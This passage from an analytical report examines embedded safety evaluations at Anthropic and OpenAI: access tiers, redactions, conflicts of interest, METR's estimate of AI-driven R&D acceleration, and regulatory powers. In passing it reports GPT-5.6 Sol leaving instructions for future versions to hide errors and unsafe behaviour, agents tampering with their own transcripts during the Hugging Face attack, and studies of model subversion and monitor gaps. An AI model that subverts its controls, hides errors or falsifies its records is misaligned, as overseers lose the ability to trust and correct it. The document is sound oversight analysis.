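4. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal what the passages said.

How much Anthropic can redact depends on how the redaction categories are worded. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, lists them as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Clubic says METR may not see those three kinds of information, and treats the redaction categories separately. If UA.News is right, Anthropic should rarely need to redact anything, because METR would mostly be writing about information outside those categories. If the categories also cover "commercially sensitive" material, they could include most of what METR learns about how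 Anthropic trains its models.

Neither Clubic nor NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* mentions a deadline for Anthropic's review or anyone who could settle a disagreement. A company could delay a report for months without vetoing it. METR seems to have had this in mind when, the day before the announcement, it proposed that developers allow timely publication and private interviews with staff, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access. Neither account says whether Anthropic agreed to private interviews, or whether it dropped the idea of having employees watch the evaluators.

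Because METR has the right to object, readers can learn when it disputes Anthropic's cuts, which they couldn't do with the redacted paragraphs that Amodei's September promise allowed. If METR doesn't object, readers know only that it accepted the cuts or chose not to fight over them. METR could tell them which by stating in every report how many passages Anthropic removed, under which category, and whether METR agreed with each removal.

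### Three tiers of access

Anthropic is setting up three tiers for its evaluators.

| Tier | What the evaluator can see | Who decides on publication | Known members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge publicly | None |
| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see | The evaluator, as in tier 2 | METR |

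SecureBio has published a trial review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. Anthropic wants new partners to show first that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work.

That is a sensible reason to limit what a new evaluator can see, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to approve its conclusions. Anthropic could protect its secrets in the first tier with the same redaction rules it uses in the other two. An evaluator hoping for promotion has to send its first reports to the company that decides whether to promote it. A reader of a favourable review from a first-tier evaluator can't tell whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

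In September, Anthropic introduced Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Neither Clubic nor NDTV gives a tier for Accenture, but NDTV reports that all the partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage, with more limited rights. As a new evaluator, Faculty would presumably need Anthropic's approval to publish. If so, it would lack the freedom that Amodei promised embedded evaluators that same month.

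### Who pays METR and Accenture

METR relies on donations and takes no money from Anthropic, though it does get free model use.

Accenture bought Faculty in 2026. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of the work, which covers simulated attacks on models, tests of their safeguards, and evaluations of whether the models behave as intended. According to Clubic, Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, in addition to their joint business group, which promotes Anthropic's AI tools.

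Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too big to depend on Anthropic, but Anthropic may be one of the largest customers of Faculty, whose staff will do the testing. Anthropic says that the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations, so it seems to accept that direct payment is a problem.

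The evaluators' open letter of September 2026, which had more than 200 signatories by mid-October, lets readers compare the two on the same terms.

| Condition in the letter | METR | Accenture and Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| No other significant commercial business with AI companies | Met, unless free model use counts as business | Not met, in the ordinary sense of "significant" |
| No payment that depends on the findings | Met, because METR takes no payment | Unknown without the contract |
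| Same access as senior staff who assess risk, except for data belonging to customers and other third parties | Partly met, because Anthropic also excludes architecture and legal advice | Undecided in September |
| Control over its own findings | Mostly met, subject to redactions | Probably not met |

METR does much better, but its ties to Anthropic aren't only financial. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say METR isn't really independent because it comes from an AI safety movement with close links to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have social ties to AI companies, and that its staff share a research centre, Constellation, with some of those companies' employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic altogether under the rules for financial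 auditors.

The letter has no condition that addresses this kind of tie. It asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, which METR does, but disclosing that people share an office doesn't weaken their friendships. Accenture's staff may well know fewer people at Anthropic, so an outsider choosing between the two evaluators would have to weigh METR's friendships against Accenture's business interests. A rule can limit financial interests more easily than friendships.

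### Measuring how much AI speeds up Anthropic

If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. In its 5 November assessment, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's description of its evidence. METR lists test scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, records of past efficiency gains, staff surveys, counts of code changes, and documents on research that AI systems had done on their own. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but only on agreed topics, which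 excluded the most sensitive ones.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

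METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it stressed that this was uncertain. Taken at face value, if the rate of improvement doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates for themselves. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. The two figures can still be compatible. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total time falls to 0.45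 + 0.55/12, or about half, so the company works about twice as fast.

METR found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. It also understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

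The doubling may be an overestimate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains that "well-specified" tasks are those a program or language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR's estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

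### What Anthropic withheld and removed

METR requested data from Anthropic for this work and did not have free use of the company's systems. Anthropic supplied most of the data. METR disclosed in its report that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow" and that Anthropic had refused a small number of requests, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

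Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believes nobody at the company knows more about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably made the assessment much better, but METR relied heavily on them to know what existed. "A small number" of refusals is also less informative than an exact count. Three refusals out of 200 requests would worry readers much less than three out of ten.

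The redactions affected the public version more. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms of this assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. METR also included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which subjects are missing.

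Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the acceleration would harm Anthropic commercially and give other developers "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

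This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods from the public, but a second evaluator could still read the full 100 pages under the same confidentiality rules and say whether METR's public conclusions follow from them. METR could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If Anthropic allowed METR to release the report in a few years, readers could use the hash to confirm that it was the original. The evaluators ask in their letter for redactions to have a time limit, which would suit this case well because research secrets lose much of their value as rivals catch up.

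### Which findings outsiders can test

Outsiders can already check part of the case for acceleration by running benchmarks on the models Anthropic has released. But thezvi points out that, from those models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The stronger case depends on unreleased models. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card, and METR's later figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer internal models.

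Three of these, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders can test them and compare the results with METR's figures. Outsiders would need to know which product is which model, since METR's names differ from Anthropic's internal ones. Anthropic may also train the models further before release, so a different score wouldn't prove that METR's was wrong.

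The refusals, the redacted evidence and METR's interpretation of that evidence are much harder to check. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, now at METR, had predicted an increase of only 15% to 30% for the year. These expectations provide some reassurance that METR wasn't simply confirming what it already believed, though the evidence that changed its mind is mostly missing from the public version.

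A second document, published the same day, reviews the August report's section on automated research. In it, METR says Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR could compare the public and private versions of the risk report because it had read both, but outsiders had no access to the private version.

In May, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review of the same section of Anthropic's February report, with an appendix explaining the differences. It also promised a further update if Anthropic's revised report contained anything that materially affected its opinion. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before and after Anthropic responded, which they can't do with the November assessment.

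Some of Anthropic's promises are now also easier to check. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety framework, the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would report "in the coming weeks" on where it stood against the framework. He gave no exact date, but anyone can see whether the report appears and whether it answers Cotra.

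### Did Anthropic keep its promise of access?

The November assessment isn't evidence on this question, because the embedded team didn't produce it. McCandlish said the assessment had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it. METR's 11 weeks overlapped with the first two weeks of the new arrangement, and people who saw both in the news could easily have mistaken the assessment for the arrangement's first result.

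METR's 20 October review of another part of the August risk report doesn't answer it either. METR describes the review as external and published it only five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team. METR's list of publications showed no report from that team by 23 November, but this means little because less than six weeks had passed since the announcement.

Anthropic named METR as its evaluator, and METR spoke publicly about the report it would write, which is good evidence that Anthropic kept the most basic part of its promise. METR would presumably have said so if its six staff had no desks or laptops. It is harder to establish whether their access matches that of Anthropic's risk teams. To check, METR could ask several members of those teams which systems they can open, compare the answers with its own list, and publish the number of differences.

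Outsiders can compare the embedded team's first report with the November assessment. If Anthropic again removes most of the important evidence, either the "narrow" redaction categories are broad or Anthropic is breaking the agreement. A report with few redactions, on a subject as sensitive as research speed, would suggest that the new terms are an improvement. The comparison would be less informative if the team's first report covers something less secret, such as how Anthropic handles incidents.

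### Bank examiners have legal powers

In its October announcement, Anthropic returned to Amodei's comparison with the examiners who work inside large banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so examiners who work there are more likely to notice a dangerous one in time. Anthropic admits that the comparison isn't perfect.

The example of bank examiners is a good argument for putting evaluators inside the company, but bankers answer examiners' questions partly because the law requires it. In the United States, federal examiners can look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it and remove its executives. If Anthropic refuses to give METR a document, METR can only report the refusal.

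Gyges objected in September that Anthropic could take away any authority METR would have over it. The October terms don't seem to change this, since neither Clubic nor NDTV mentions a minimum period of access. Anthropic may therefore still be able to remove METR's staff after a critical report, which a bank can't do to its examiners.

National banks pay for their own supervision, but the regulator sets the fees and chooses the examiners, whereas Anthropic could decide not to hire Accenture again. American law bars a bank's senior examiners from working for that bank for a year after they leave the regulator. Neither account of METR's terms mentions a similar rule, and METR disclosed that one evaluator on the November assessment had been in talks with Anthropic about a job.

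METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can tell the public what it found, while their reports are confidential. This matters because an examiner's legal powers help only if the regulator uses them. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 even though its supervisors had already identified many of its weaknesses, and its depositors could not read the supervisors' findings.

METR could also leave Anthropic and explain why. This would embarrass a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the threat gives METR some influence. But METR would lose its access by leaving, so it would probably put up with many smaller disagreements first.

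## OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

A month after METR's team started work inside Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026. It names four "embedded assessors", OpenAI's term for embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

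In September, Altman matched Amodei's pledge of "employee-like access". OpenAI's November offer was narrower. Its post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, promises assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, talks with staff, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). OpenAI agreed different terms with each organisation, as this wording allowed.

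### What each assessor will do

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the training or controls meant to constrain it or its successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company had already published findings of similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

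Apollo will test four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's post:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The strength of the claim about internal use depends on the claim about detectable reasoning. Suppose Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no subversion. If it would recognise every attempt, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 sessions contain one, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. If Apollo can detect only one attempt in five from the models' written reasoning, that upper bound rises to about 1 in 200. Readers of Apollo's report will therefore need to know how many sessions Apollo read, who chose them, and how often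 its method detects planted examples.

Apollo's finding on detectability would also be evidence about whether Tomek Korbak's warnings to OpenAI were right. Apollo plans one report on detectability, tests and internal use, and another on training incentives.

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for attempts that score well. METR will look for unintended behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring systems, but OpenAI describes that agreement as only preliminary.

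Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after the main phase of training, to see how well they catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). In July, the Future of Life Institute looked for an outside check of a company's own tests and did not find one. Transluce's review is close to such a check, although it concerns models' tendencies rather than their abilities.

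The table lists the terms of the agreements. A dash means that NPR, Mother Jones and ITPro do not report that term for that assessor.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | — | Number not announced; OpenAI approves each person | Interpretability researchers; number — |
| Duration | Four months; no start date announced | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
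| Question | Do models try to subvert training or controls? | What bad behaviour occurred in the largest training run? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | What is happening inside models during training? |
| Data | Code, datasets, training results, reasoning and checkpoints, for agreed models and periods | Checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records, for one run | A handful of models, written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
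| Contact with employees | Only people OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | — | Only pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Publication | Two reports, after redactions | Findings, after redactions | Its own report, after redactions, with no results on internal-only models | Will publish findings as the work goes on |
| Payment | — | None, if METR follows its usual policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
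| Conflict disclosures | — | In its reports, under its own policy | AEF-1 disclosure in the final report; OpenAI also screens staff | — |

The fullest public terms belong to the shortest of the arrangements with a known length, because Transluce chose to set them out itself.

### Talking to approved employees

Apollo may speak only to employees on OpenAI's approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

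A list keeps six visitors from interrupting hundreds of busy people and limits how many employees might give away a trade secret. But it works badly for finding the facts that matter most, which few people know and nobody has thought to ask about. Suppose OpenAI approves 15 people out of a department of 200, and the list is effectively random. If ten people in the department know about a problem, the chance that at least one of them is on the list is 55%. If only three know, the chance falls to 21%, and a company that wanted to hide the problem could make it zero by leaving them off.

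The rule for people not on the list is probably the more serious restriction, because OpenAI will hear about the conversation before an employee can mention something awkward. After the dismissals of Korbak and his colleagues, some employees may be unwilling to take that risk.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These messages would give an assessor dated, written evidence of what people knew, and the assessor could search them without telling anyone what they were looking for. Without access to them, Apollo has to rely more on conversations, and its agreement limits what it can publish from those.

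### When OpenAI has to vouch for a fact

Apollo can publish something an employee said only if it has independent proof or OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees sometimes misremember things, repeat rumours or see only part of a project, and a report that quoted one mistaken engineer could mislead readers. A formal attestation is also better evidence than an informal remark, because OpenAI would find it hard to disown if it turned out to be false.

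But the rule gives the company under assessment some control over whether evidence against it is published. METR had more freedom in August, when it could publish what OpenAI's researchers had said about earlier message boards without confirming it. Under Apollo's terms, METR would have needed OpenAI's formal confirmation or proof from another source to publish that claim. The public might not have learned that the problem started before the period METR was allowed to examine.

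As a compromise, assessors could publish such claims with a label, such as "two employees told us this and OpenAI declined to confirm it", so that readers could decide how much weight to give them. If OpenAI won't accept that, Apollo could at least publish how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI granted, refused or reworded, without revealing any secrets.

### What OpenAI can take out

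OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Earlier in the process, OpenAI may withhold data if sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons, but according to UA.News it agreed not to withhold data because it might look bad.

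Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps this part of the agreement, because almost any embarrassing document inside an AI company also contains something confidential. If OpenAI removes a chart that shows its monitors missing bad behaviour, it can truthfully say that the chart reveals how the monitors work. Apollo would have to judge OpenAI's motive from which charts it removed. If OpenAI removed nine of ten unfavourable charts and only two of ten favourable ones with similar technical detail, that would be strong evidence that it was removing charts because they were unfavourable, but only Apollo and OpenAI would have seen the charts.

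Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has editorial control of its report, but that OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category could cover nearly everything Transluce finds, since Transluce is working inside OpenAI to see what isn't public. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

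Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a serious gap because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. If Transluce had found signs of trouble in that model before the attack, these terms would have stopped it from telling the public.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation that Transluce describes as independent, will still receive the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, or go straight to the committee if that fails. This goes beyond the White House Accord, which only required signatories to designate a board committee to receive reports. But every step of the appeal stays within OpenAI's own structure, and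 Transluce's account includes no outside arbitrator or deadline for a decision.

The most useful protection is the right to describe these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has promised, more specifically, to report what additional access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. However, an assessor can't request something it doesn't know about, so it can't report a refusal either.

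### One awkward fact, from conversation to report

An invented example shows how these rules work together. Suppose an OpenAI engineer knows that the company switched off one of the monitors on its internal AI agents for nine days because it kept raising false alarms. This would weaken any claim that models had not attempted subversion during internal use, because monitoring was incomplete for those nine days. Suppose also that Apollo, whose terms on staff conversations are the clearest, is working in the same building.

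| Where the fact could stop | Why | What readers would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The scope | The agents ran on a model, or in weeks, that the agreement doesn't cover | The limits of Apollo's work, but not the fact |
| The conversation | The engineer isn't on the approved list and doesn't want OpenAI to know she spoke | Nothing |
| The records | OpenAI withholds the monitor's logs, citing security | That Apollo could not check something about monitoring |
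| The attestation | OpenAI declines to vouch for what she said | That OpenAI declined, and what Apollo could not conclude as a result |
| The redaction | OpenAI removes the name of the monitor, the dates and the reason | Apollo's conclusion, with less evidence for it |

OpenAI could also attest to a weaker version of the fact. For example, it might offer to attest that "monitoring coverage was reduced for a limited period", which is true but would not alarm readers. Apollo would then have to choose between publishing the weaker statement and reporting that OpenAI had refused the stronger one.

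If the engineer speaks and Apollo finds the logs, Apollo doesn't need an attestation. OpenAI can still redact confidential details, but under the agreement it can't make Apollo drop a conclusion because OpenAI dislikes it. Documents therefore give an assessor the best chance of publishing what it finds, and an assessor who hears something important should ask for the records before asking for an attestation.

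As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 40% chance that Apollo hears about the monitor. If it does, suppose there is a 50% chance that it can find records and, if it can't, a 30% chance that OpenAI attests to the fact. The fact then has a 26% chance of appearing in the report (0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3)), and there is a 14% chance that readers learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Most of the loss occurs in the other 60% of cases, where Apollo never hears about the monitor, so its right to describe the limits of its work doesn't help.

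If OpenAI agreed to attest to every true statement, the chance of publication would rise from 26% to 40%. If it instead dropped the approved list, and this doubled the chance that Apollo heard about the monitor, the chance of publication would rise to 52%. These inputs are guesses, but the results suggest that critics are right to worry about the list at least as much as about the redactions.

If the agents ran on an internal-only model, Transluce could give its findings to the board committee but could not publish them, whatever evidence it had.

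### Conflict checks and cooling-off periods

OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. NPR, Mother Jones and ITPro did not report how long the cooling-off periods last or who they apply to, and Transluce does not mention them in its list of terms.

As with any cooling-off period, the most important detail is whether the rule covers moves to OpenAI itself or only to its rivals. A company negotiating to protect its secrets has an obvious reason to restrict moves to rivals, but much less reason to restrict moves to itself.

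A rule about working with rival companies would affect METR more than most evaluators, because it has also embedded staff at Anthropic. METR could probably comply with a ban on working at both companies at once by using separate teams. But fewer of its staff could then compare how the two companies handle the same problem, and that comparison is one of the main advantages of having the same evaluator at both.

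To check compliance, an outsider would need to know the rule, the names of the embedded staff and the date their access ended. Anyone could then easily look up, a year later, where the six people from Apollo work. It would also help if OpenAI disclosed whether it had made any exceptions, since a move to OpenAI after three months could look like a breach when the company had formally waived the rule.

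Disclosures of conflicts are harder to check, and it matters who receives them. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot starts, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This reasonably lets OpenAI keep out someone who is about to join a competitor, but it also gives the company a say over who assesses it. If METR's agreement has the same clause, OpenAI could reject Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR hired after OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected him of leaking. Transluce has promised to report declined requests for access, but that promise doesn't mention people whom OpenAI rejects. Stating the number of rejections in each final report would fill that gap.

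### Goodfire's position

Goodfire differs from the other three in what it will do and for whom. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training runs and fix undesired behaviour. ITPro and thezvi both quote OpenAI as calling its own researchers the "primary audience" for this work, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work but welcomes it because it gives OpenAI more help with interpretability.

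That description seems fair, because a consultant who helps a company find faults in its product can make the product much safer but does not give the public an independent opinion of it. Goodfire would also be assessing training runs that it had helped to correct. For checking OpenAI's promise, it is more accurate to count three independent assessors than four.

Goodfire also has ties to two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bak-Coleman noted Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, which dates from 2025. AEF-1 would require an evaluator to disclose such a stake. As is normal for a minority stake, it doesn't give Anthropic a right to see what Goodfire learns at OpenAI, but readers of any Goodfire report on OpenAI should be told that a rival of OpenAI owns part of Goodfire.

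Goodfire's tie to OpenAI is much less certain. thezvi passes on a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He links to a post on X about the report and cites no confirmation from either company. If the story is true, Goodfire is assessing a possible buyer, and a 1% change in a $5 billion price would be worth $50 million to Goodfire's owners. But if they refused the offer, they may be less eager to please OpenAI than the size of the sum suggests.

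OpenAI has confirmed who Goodfire works for, and Anthropic's investment is established. The claim of purchase talks rests on a second-hand account of one news report. None of this is evidence that Goodfire would distort a finding.

### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

The best evidence about access comes from Transluce, one of the assessors. It writes that the pilot gives it information outsiders have not generally had, but that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access. This admission therefore carries more weight than it would coming from a critic.

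Before they signed, Apollo and METR had also described the access they thought they needed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that final testing of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, and calls for "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later Apollo accepted an approved list and a fixed set of models and periods, and called the result a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation. METR wrote in October that outsiders running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying similar questions. In a footnote that Mother Jones found in its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

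Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his description of the access. They don't show whether OpenAI intends to expand that access.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

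Ahmad's point is valid but limited. Six people can't examine a whole company in four months, and precise questions produce findings that others can check. An assessor who had a badge but no plan might learn less than Apollo will. thezvi also credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, and hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller access Altman promised.

The reply about standards is weaker. The industry has not agreed on any, but the evaluators' September letter had already proposed a definition of suitable access. More importantly, the meaning of "employee-like" does not depend on an industry standard. OpenAI can compare what an assessor may open with what its own safety researchers may open. Those researchers can presumably read Slack and speak to a colleague without asking permission.

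Some parts of the pledge can be checked now. OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and it has signed agreements that the organisations involved confirm. It also promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its own access is not employee-like. Apollo's isn't either, on any ordinary meaning of the term, given its approved list and lack of Slack. The pledge to match Anthropic also implied ongoing access, but the two arrangements with a known length run for six weeks and four months.

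Altman set no date, so OpenAI can always say full access is still coming. But Amodei had committed Anthropic to acting "now", and matching that commitment would seem to include matching its timing. By mid-November, METR had been inside Anthropic for a month on terms much closer to the September promise.

Outsiders will find it easier to judge in 2027 whether access deepens. Transluce's six weeks end around the middle of January, and Apollo's four months end in mid-March at the earliest, assuming its team started on the day of the announcement. Reports may appear some time after the work ends, because OpenAI's protocols allow for responsible disclosure periods, which give a developer time to fix a problem before anyone describes it publicly.

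Transluce's report should be especially informative because of its list of requests. The pilot will have been a first step if OpenAI approved most of them and the next agreement includes staff interviews, internal messages and results on unreleased models. If OpenAI refused most of them and early 2027 passes without a new agreement, outsiders will have a dated record to compare with OpenAI's statement that it expected to go further.

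## What governments and courts can demand

A government can fine a developer that withholds records or ask a judge to order it to produce them, while embedded evaluators can only report the refusal. By the end of 2026, several governments had such powers over AI companies and were starting to use them. But officials must keep much of what they receive confidential, so the public may learn only that someone in government has seen it.

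### Powers to demand records

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent its first binding requests that month.

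A company that ignores a request from the European Commission, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The rule against incomplete answers matters most for promises to share safety data. A developer that gives an evaluator only selected documents may be keeping to their agreement, but giving the Commission the same selection may break the law.

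The Commission still has to find out that something is missing. It must also protect trade secrets, so outsiders probably won't get to read developers' answers. The Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market, so a developer could argue that they don't cover an internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, relies more on publication. Most of its duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek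 penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to publish similar information. They will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also file registration-style disclosures and help pay for the law's administration (Cooley, 2026).

Neither state requires developers to give outsiders access. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that both require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but in a policy that each developer writes for itself. A developer could presumably comply by describing very little outside testing.

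The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and written answers from companies and ask a federal court to enforce its demands. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency normally keeps the material it collects confidential during an investigation, and outsiders may never learn what it contains if the agency closes the inquiry without suing anyone.

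### Which incidents developers must report

California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, and Illinois uses the same definition in its 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). An incident counts if someone dies or is injured because of stolen model weights or a loss of control, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident can also count without any injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

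The Hugging Face attack happened while California's definition was in force. It injured nobody, so the clause on deception is the only one likely to apply. That clause could apply because some of the agents tampered with their own transcripts during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that the tampering was too minor to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and that it therefore had nothing to report, even though it lost control of hundreds of agents.

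The public won't see the individual reports either. Illinois exempts them from freedom of information requests and will publish only anonymised totals, starting by January 2029. These might show how many incidents developers reported, but not which companies had them.

### Whom an employee can safely tell

California and Illinois both protect some employees who report dangers, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously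 inside the company and must send them monthly updates on what the company is doing in response.

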